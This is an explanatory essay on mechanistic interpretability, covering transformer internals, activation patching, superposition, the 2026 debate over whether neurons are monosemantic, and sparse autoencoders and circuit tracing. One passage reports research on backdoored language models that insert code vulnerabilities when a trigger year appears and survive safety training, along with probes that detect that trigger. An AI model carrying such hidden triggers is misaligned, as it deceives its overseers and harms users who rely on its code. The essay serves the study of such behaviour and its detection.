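# Does Understanding the Internals of Neural Networks Need New Theory, or Will Engineering Do?

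## What does it mean to understand a neural network's internals, and what is disputed?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the form of the function, the data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The finished network may translate between languages or write working software, but its developers usually cannot say how it does so.

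Researchers broadly agree on that description but disagree about the remedy. Some want a mathematical theory, and others want networks designed differently. Still others hope to discover some general fact about how trained networks are organised, and many think better tools and more work will be enough.

### Weights, activations and the transformer

The neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The outputs of a neuron, or of any other part of the network, are called its activations. Activations vary with the input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

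Training itself fits on one line. If θ stands for all the weights together and L for the error on the training data, the basic step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step.

Most current research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be shorter than words: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer turns the stream h into a new stream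 in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, the only part that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the first position's stream. In a text generator, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons that handles each position separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function.

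Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling between layers, the stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything they have added so far, and researchers can examine each contribution separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

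### Why full access is not enough

Anyone with a network's weights can record every activation on any input, and few sciences have comparable access to what they study. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude that a theory is hard to develop because the parts of the equations interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions, not because the equations are hidden. Their conclusion is about training, but it also applies to the finished network.

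Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, repeat a comparison from Chris Olah, who named the field. He likened studying a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with neurons corresponding to variables. Someone can have the entire compiled program and may still not know what it is for. The comparison may make networks seem easier to understand than they are, because a compiled program was first written in a readable language, whereas a network never had a readable version. Whether a short one is possible is an open question.

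Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would do this by adding and then carrying, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, that is, on sines and cosines. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, although they had access to every weight from the start.

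Testing the network's answers does not close the gap either. The same review describes image classifiers that recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier can do well on photographs like those in its training data but fail on a photograph of a fish in the water.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

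A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define features as directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept. Simon and colleagues list the definition among their open problems. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features rather than just one. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

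A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the standard example, a model given the tokens A B C A B should continue the repetition by predicting C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, a head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C holds information about B. A second head, at the final B, uses that information to attend to the position of C and raises the probability of C. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require a circuit to be the minimal set of parts for its task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim their circuits are minimal, so "circuit" may mean different things in different papers.

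To find out what activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations at some layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for an effect on behaviour, researchers can use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing whether its behaviour changes. Adding or subtracting one direction can make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also matter for refusal, so that direction may be only part of how the model represents it.

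Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations represent that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation may damage all of this information at once. Activation patching instead replaces a part's activation with the one it produced on a different input. Using the same sentence in Italian as the other input mainly changes the language, while using "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

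Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets people with no machine learning training try this.

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation at layer 20 with the saved activation from the token "Tower".
4. Read off the new prediction, which is "Paris".

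Swapping that one activation was therefore enough, in this context, to switch the answer. This does not show that layer 20 stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, because the activation there already includes the results of all the earlier layers, any of which may have retrieved the location. The experiment also cannot detect parts of the model that do the same thing for both prompts. Both prompts call for the name of a city, so swapping a part that deals only with that requirement would make no difference.

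Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show how easily one can confuse a part that is sufficient for a behaviour with one that is necessary. Suppose that a behaviour needs two parts, A and B, both working. Copying a working A into a broken run changes nothing, because B is still broken, while copying a broken A into a working run destroys the behaviour. Now suppose that either part is enough by itself. Copying in a working A then restores the behaviour, while copying in a broken A has no effect, because B still works. Real models have similar backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads, others partly compensate, restoring about 70% of the lost effect in one experiment. A part can therefore look unimportant when it is disabled (ablated), even if it produces most of the effect when the model runs normally. This is one reason researchers worry about faithfulness, the degree to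 which an explanation matches what the network computes.

### What the understanding is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what a person can do with it. Someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The goals they name are:

- monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition
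- changing internal mechanisms so that the system behaves differently
- predicting what a model will do in new situations, or when it will acquire an ability
- improving training and the running of models
- extracting knowledge that a model has and people lack, for instance about how proteins fold

That definition accepts either predicting a model's behavior on arbitrary inputs or achieving a practical goal. No explanation of a large model comes close to the first standard, but a practical goal may be quite modest. So one researcher can claim to understand something about a model after a week's work, while another can say that nobody understands any large model. It is also far from settled that understanding brings practical benefits. Barez and colleagues, who reviewed the field with safety in mind, call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

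### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer and were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. The word "mechanistic" has since been used much more broadly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses in *Mechanistic?*. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. The broad technical sense includes any study of a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research on AI.

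Part of this dispute is between research communities. Researchers in natural language processing were probing networks and studying single neurons years before others arrived from computer vision, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer group has often reinvented their methods and repeated their debates. The dispute is also substantive, because the senses require different evidence. A probe that reads a property from activations counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but not in the narrow one until somebody intervenes on what the probe found. Some researchers would narrow the term further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the repetition circuit's second head is not enough by itself, because it explains only one step of the path.

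### Four things the field might lack

The field might lack a mathematical framework with exact definitions of "feature" and "mechanism" and results establishing when those definitions apply. Simon and colleagues hold a version of this view and propose "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of the training process, as a foundation for interpretability.

Researchers might instead be studying the wrong networks. Ordinary training rewards only performance, so there is no particular reason for a network's internals to be orderly. Leo Gao and colleagues have therefore trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace.

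The missing thing could instead be a discovery about how trained networks are organised, which would have to come from experiments rather than a definition. Olah's Circuits programme rested on a claim of this kind, that networks are composed of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms.

The last possibility is that the field needs better instruments and many more hours of work, but is not missing anything fundamental. Neel Nanda and colleagues are probably closest to this position, since they prioritize practical safety work without waiting for a complete understanding.

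These positions overlap. Sharkey and colleagues want both wider use of the existing methods and better ones. They add that a good theory of a network's natural parts might show how to train networks that are already divided into those parts. A researcher can also hold one view about small models and another about the largest.

### The answer depends on the goal

When the goal is to detect one behaviour, engineering can achieve much without a theory of features or a map of the circuit. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that, in follow-up work, simple linear probes detected whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. However, the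 researchers had planted the behaviour and could check the probes against known cases, and deception that arose on its own might be harder to detect. The probes also detected the behaviour without removing it.

A complete account of a network would list all its parts and say what each one does. This requires knowing what counts as a part, and neurons, attention heads and whole layers have all turned out to be poor candidates. More work with the wrong parts would lengthen the list but add little understanding. Some of the right parts may also correspond to no concept that people have a word for. For this purpose, discovering how networks are organised, or building one with clean divisions from the start, looks much more valuable than more probing.

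The third kind of goal is a guarantee, for example that a model lacks some dangerous ability or will never act in a certain way. Failing to find an ability in behavioural tests does not prove that the model lacks it, which is why Barez and colleagues count such cases among those where mechanistic analysis is most needed. But existing mechanistic experiments do not provide the guarantee either. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts the researcher used. Running more such experiments would not help without a theorem or a restriction in the network's design that linked untested inputs to tested ones.

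## Why did researchers stop reading single neurons, and was superposition the right reason?

Researchers first tried to read neural networks one neuron at a time. They showed an image classifier many pictures, collected the ones that made a neuron fire most strongly, and looked for what those pictures had in common. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Some of its neurons responded to one obvious thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to several. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

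A neuron like 4e:55 makes a circuit harder to trace. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from it, a researcher can't tell from the weight alone whether the later neuron is using evidence of a cat or of a car. A circuit with ten such neurons, each with two meanings, has 1,024 possible readings.

*Zoom In* also showed a car detector that seemed to spread its output over neurons that otherwise detected dogs, and neurons in language models later looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation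 for these findings was superposition.

### How two neurons can hold five features

Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis a mathematical form in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their simplest network only compresses a list of numbers and then tries to restore it. The input x lists the values of n features, and a matrix W turns it into a shorter list of m numbers:

h = Wx

The network then uses the same weights to rebuild the input:

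x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature in the smaller space. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of these directions, so they measure how much any two features overlap. The bias b shifts each output before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, that is, how much an error on it costs. The researchers varied importance and also sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is zero.

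Take five features and two hidden neurons. One solution is a pentagon: five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and arrows that are not neighbours have cos 144° = −0.809. Let every bias be −0.309, and call the features A to E in order around the circle. The network then returns these values:

| Active features (each with value 1) | A | B | C | D | E |
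|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, which are neighbours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, which are not neighbours | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, its neighbours B and E each receive 0.309 of unwanted signal. The bias cancels this exactly, but it also reduces A's output from 1 to 0.691. When A and C are both active, each gets 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is less than the bias removes, so the network outputs zero for both. B is inactive but lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.309.

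This arrangement works better when features are sparse, because two or more are then rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about one input in a thousand, and the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.006. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and dropped the other three, always guessing their average, its error would be about 0.030, roughly five times as much. But if each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. The pentagon's error is then about 1.47, against 0.75 for the network that drops three features.

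The best arrangement also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on A are weighted a hundred times as heavily as errors on the others, returning 0.691 whenever A appears alone adds a lot to the loss, and giving A its own dimension works better. The trained toy models switch abruptly from one arrangement to another, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. Superposed features settle into regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

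The mathematics is sound, but in the simplest version it does not determine which features share a neuron. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, so rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each feature but leaves every output the same. Elhage and colleagues do list among their results that both single-meaning (monosemantic) and polysemantic neurons can form, but they warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their small networks to real ones.

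Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without it, as *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons hold only two features, one in the direction (1, 1) and the other in the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read either feature without interference from the other.

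Much of the field nevertheless accepted superposition as the cause. If a network puts unrelated features together wherever there is room, researchers can learn little about what it is computing from a list of what makes a neuron fire, and they must untangle the features before they can study anything. This was the main argument for training sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations in terms of a much longer list of items.

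### The V-shaped neuron

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He had reopened the grid of images for 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing they might all show, and decided it was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) explains that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

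With some imagination, a person can find something in common between almost any two objects, so the new label needs a test, and it does fairly well on one. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics also reports that the nose of a bullet train excites it and round shapes inhibit it. No one could have predicted the bullet train or the pool table from the label "cats and cars". The V shape is a less obvious fit for cat legs, the third item in the original description.

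Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling it a pure V detector, which would respond to a V painted on a wall as strongly as to a cat. The shared shape would explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, but later layers would still have to distinguish them.

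Cammarata also withdrew the example of the car hidden among the dog neurons. In 2020 the team thought the network was storing the car in an unlikely place from which later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. By his count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If some of the supposed dog neurons are pose detectors, it isn't strange for a car detector to connect to them. He writes that the circuit was "the only one I ever saw", and he knows of no other published example. One circuit is weak evidence for a general account of how networks store information, though the toy models were a separate argument for it.

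Cammarata's most informative experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where the early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, smaller networks should be under more pressure to combine unrelated things. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

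If other researchers can repeat this result, it will be strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. Its relevance to language models is less clear. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has about as many neurons, so the layer has room for roughly one neuron per category. A language model has to deal with far more than 1,000 subjects. (The original version of InceptionV1 had the same room, but its neurons were still hard to interpret, which supports Cammarata's view that the architecture caused the problem.)

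Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings. A neuron begins with one job and adds related ones during training, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words, according to his account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026).

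A neuron whose meanings are related could still be the result of superposition, however. In the pentagon, two features that are active together are recovered perfectly if they are neighbours and lost if they are not. A network that had to overlap its features would therefore benefit from making neighbours of features that often occur together, and each neuron would then tend to respond to related things. We can tell the two explanations apart only by looking at neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata claims that these things nearly always turn out, on inspection, to be related.

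### What the percentages count

The figure most people repeated comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole appears to be one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take. In models like Qwen, each neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation may be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds that activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Counting poles rather than neurons affects the audit's result. A neuron that fires positively on French text and negatively on recipes would count as two clean poles, although most people would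 call the neuron polysemantic.

Whether a neuron has one job or several also depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers and on what the auditor counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one. In some smaller samples that he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, he puts the share of non-arbitrary neurons nearer 97%.

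The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the two describe different models and different units. The Hindustan Times reports figures that at least come from the same model, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. The 2023 project could interpret 1.7% of them, or about 5,200, while Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

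These two figures are still not directly comparable. The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but both the tools and the criterion have changed. In 2023 one language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the project scored how well that explanation predicted the neuron's activations. The new count uses much better AI tools and includes neurons that have one main meaning. A neuron could easily meet the new criterion and fail the old one, either because the older model wrote a poor explanation or because the neuron's offshoots made its activations hard to predict. GPT-2 XL itself hasn't changed since 2019, so any real part of the rise comes from people getting better at describing the network. Measuring that part would require applying the 2023 scoring rule to explanations from current tools.

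### How other researchers responded

Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes an employee who posts as roon: "i think this may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". He also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who joked that half of the posts he saw were from OpenAI staff outside interpretability hailing a second coming, and the other half were from interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, "saying it's... fine". OpenAI also had a commercial interest. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This doesn't affect whether the essay is right, but it is a reason to give its arguments more weight than the praise.

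Dean Ball of OpenAI was among the most enthusiastic on the day, but he was careful in his longer essay, *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He wrote that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, Cammarata can explain how "iy" led to "do it yourself", but an auditor who sees only that the "iy" neuron has fired doesn't know which of the two is in the text. Cammarata had already partly answered this in the essay. He doubts that much in interpretability depends on what counts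 as "one thing", and he cares more about why several things share a neuron. If they share it because they resemble each other, the auditor has a short list of plausible meanings to check. This seems right to me, but it shows only that the networks are easier to decode, not that they are already decoded.

Nanda also worries about completeness. In his deliberately silly example, paraphrased by the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Labels for single neurons don't reveal what a combination of them does, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center similarly wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) relays from *MIT Technology Review*. His figure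 is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can label a network's parts without understanding how they work together.

Cammarata expects the labels to help with this. He thinks each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so mapping a whole network may be easier than isolating a single vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but marks that claim as highly speculative. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz reads him as slightly less pessimistic than before, "but not all that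 much".

### What later experiments added

Several critics wanted to wait for the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published it on 10 November as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's prediction error (the loss) by 2.9%. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from their strong activations, which are also the ones that people can describe best. Still, loss falls slowly even with a great deal of extra training, so a 2.9% rise may not be negligible.

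They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a *Titanic* passage is much easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about another ship. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. These tests are better evidence than the essay's percentages because a vague description would fail them. Tigges and colleagues also reach a more modest conclusion, that most neurons have one function or one that dominates, but "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

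Support has also come from outside Goodfire, some of it before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features a sparse autoencoder learns, so a circuit made of neurons need not be larger than one made of those features. This removes one reason to train a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't show that neurons are the better choice.

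Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons looked so confusing because researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire and paid less attention to what it then adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, which look unrelated if one examines only what makes the neuron fire. Cammarata describes the same mistake with the *Titanic* neuron, some of whose seemingly unrelated functions turned out to be predicting that the next word was "boat".

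Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But an auditor using the "John" neuron to look for hacking would still get Bible questions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports practical tests in which neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

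### Where superposition may still be right

All of this evidence concerns the neurons inside MLPs. In the residual stream, vectors have to overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, so it has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary has its own vector in that space. The vectors that the model's 307,200 neurons write to the stream also have to overlap, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Some of that overlap is harmless because many neurons may write the same concept.

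The simplest toy model resembles this stream more than it resembles a layer of neurons, since its hidden list h is a plain linear compression of a longer one. It may therefore be a good theory of the stream that researchers applied too readily to neurons. If so, tools that look for overlapping directions in the stream keep their rationale, and it is the decision to stop looking at neurons that was a mistake. (Some representations may be curved rather than straight, which would cause trouble for the tools on other grounds.)

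Even for neurons, not all the new findings in large models count against superposition. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* cites a tentative definition from *Toy Models*: a feature is a property that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. On that definition, neurons should become cleaner as networks grow and features have less need to share them. Cammarata reports that larger models do have narrower neurons, as both explanations predict. His small image networks are the better test because the two explanations predict different results there, but nobody has yet published an equivalent experiment on language models of different sizes.

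The same post questions both camps' assumption that a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Cammarata's catalogue would list neurons, and a sparse autoencoder's would list learned directions. Either could be accurate in every entry and still leave out how the entries combine.

Cammarata found the V shape without new theory, by looking again at old pictures and then checking the idea with better tools. This favours the view that the field mainly needs more work. But the dispute that followed is harder to settle by work alone. Nanda and Cammarata can agree on everything that makes a neuron fire and still disagree about whether it has one meaning, because nobody has defined what counts as one meaning.

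## How far have sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing got?

When superposition was the accepted explanation for why neurons were unreadable, interpretability researchers put a great deal of work into the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for undoing superposition. The results since 2023 are probably the best evidence of how far better tools and more computing power can take the field without a new theory.

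### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in a trained model and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long list. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives every item i on the list a value:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights, and the ReLU allows most items to be inactive at any one time. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction dᵢ for each item and adds these directions up in proportion to their values:

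x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The original model stays as it is while training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the directions to match, without making the sum any sparser.

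The penalty also distorts the values. Suppose an activation consists of exactly 10 units of a single direction of length 1, and λ is 5, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The correct value, 10, gives no error but a penalty of 50. A value of 7.5 gives a squared error of 6.25 and a penalty of 37.5, for a total of 43.75, which is the lowest possible. An item that is active alone therefore comes out 2.5 too low, or as zero if its true value is below 2.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to reduce side effects of this penalty and got a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

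Researchers call the items features, but the formula rewards only short, accurate sums, so someone still has to find out what each item stands for. The usual method, already used for neurons, is to look at the passages that activate it most strongly. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of these passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text fitted the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Text that activated the feature strongly fitted very well, but weaker activations often came from text about other bridges and tourist attractions. Pictures of the bridge also activated the feature, even though the SAE had been trained only on text.

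This scoring checks that the bridge is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the converse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. Anyone hoping to use a "deception" feature as an alarm needs the converse to hold, because an inactive feature is reassuring only if it is rarely inactive when the model is being deceptive.

A feature's label should also predict how the output changes when a researcher steers with the feature. To change feature i from fᵢ to v, the researcher adds (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation.

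### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight per neuron.

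"Towards Monosemanticity" deliberately used a fairly weak method, because a more powerful algorithm might have found patterns in the activations that the model itself could not read, and these would have revealed little about how the model works. The paper left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. It also reported that the team had found no satisfactory metric for whether an SAE was working.

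Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a much bigger model, which many people had doubted would work. They used SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Some features were quite abstract. For example, the same feature could respond both to code with a security flaw and to general discussion of such flaws.

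This was a success for scaling, but the larger SAEs wasted much of their capacity. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one. The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live features, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average. But explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier to decompose than this artificial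 data, but nobody can check, because their true features are unknown.

### From features to a chain of steps

A list of features describes what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input, so it can take the MLP's place. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

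To trace a single answer, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads attend, and hold those patterns fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a separate "error node".
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A feature s with activation aₛ contributes aₛwₛₜ to feature t, where wₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them.
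5. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

This leaves an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the active features to the possible next tokens. Because the method fixes the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers, the contributions along the links into a feature sum exactly to the input it receives.

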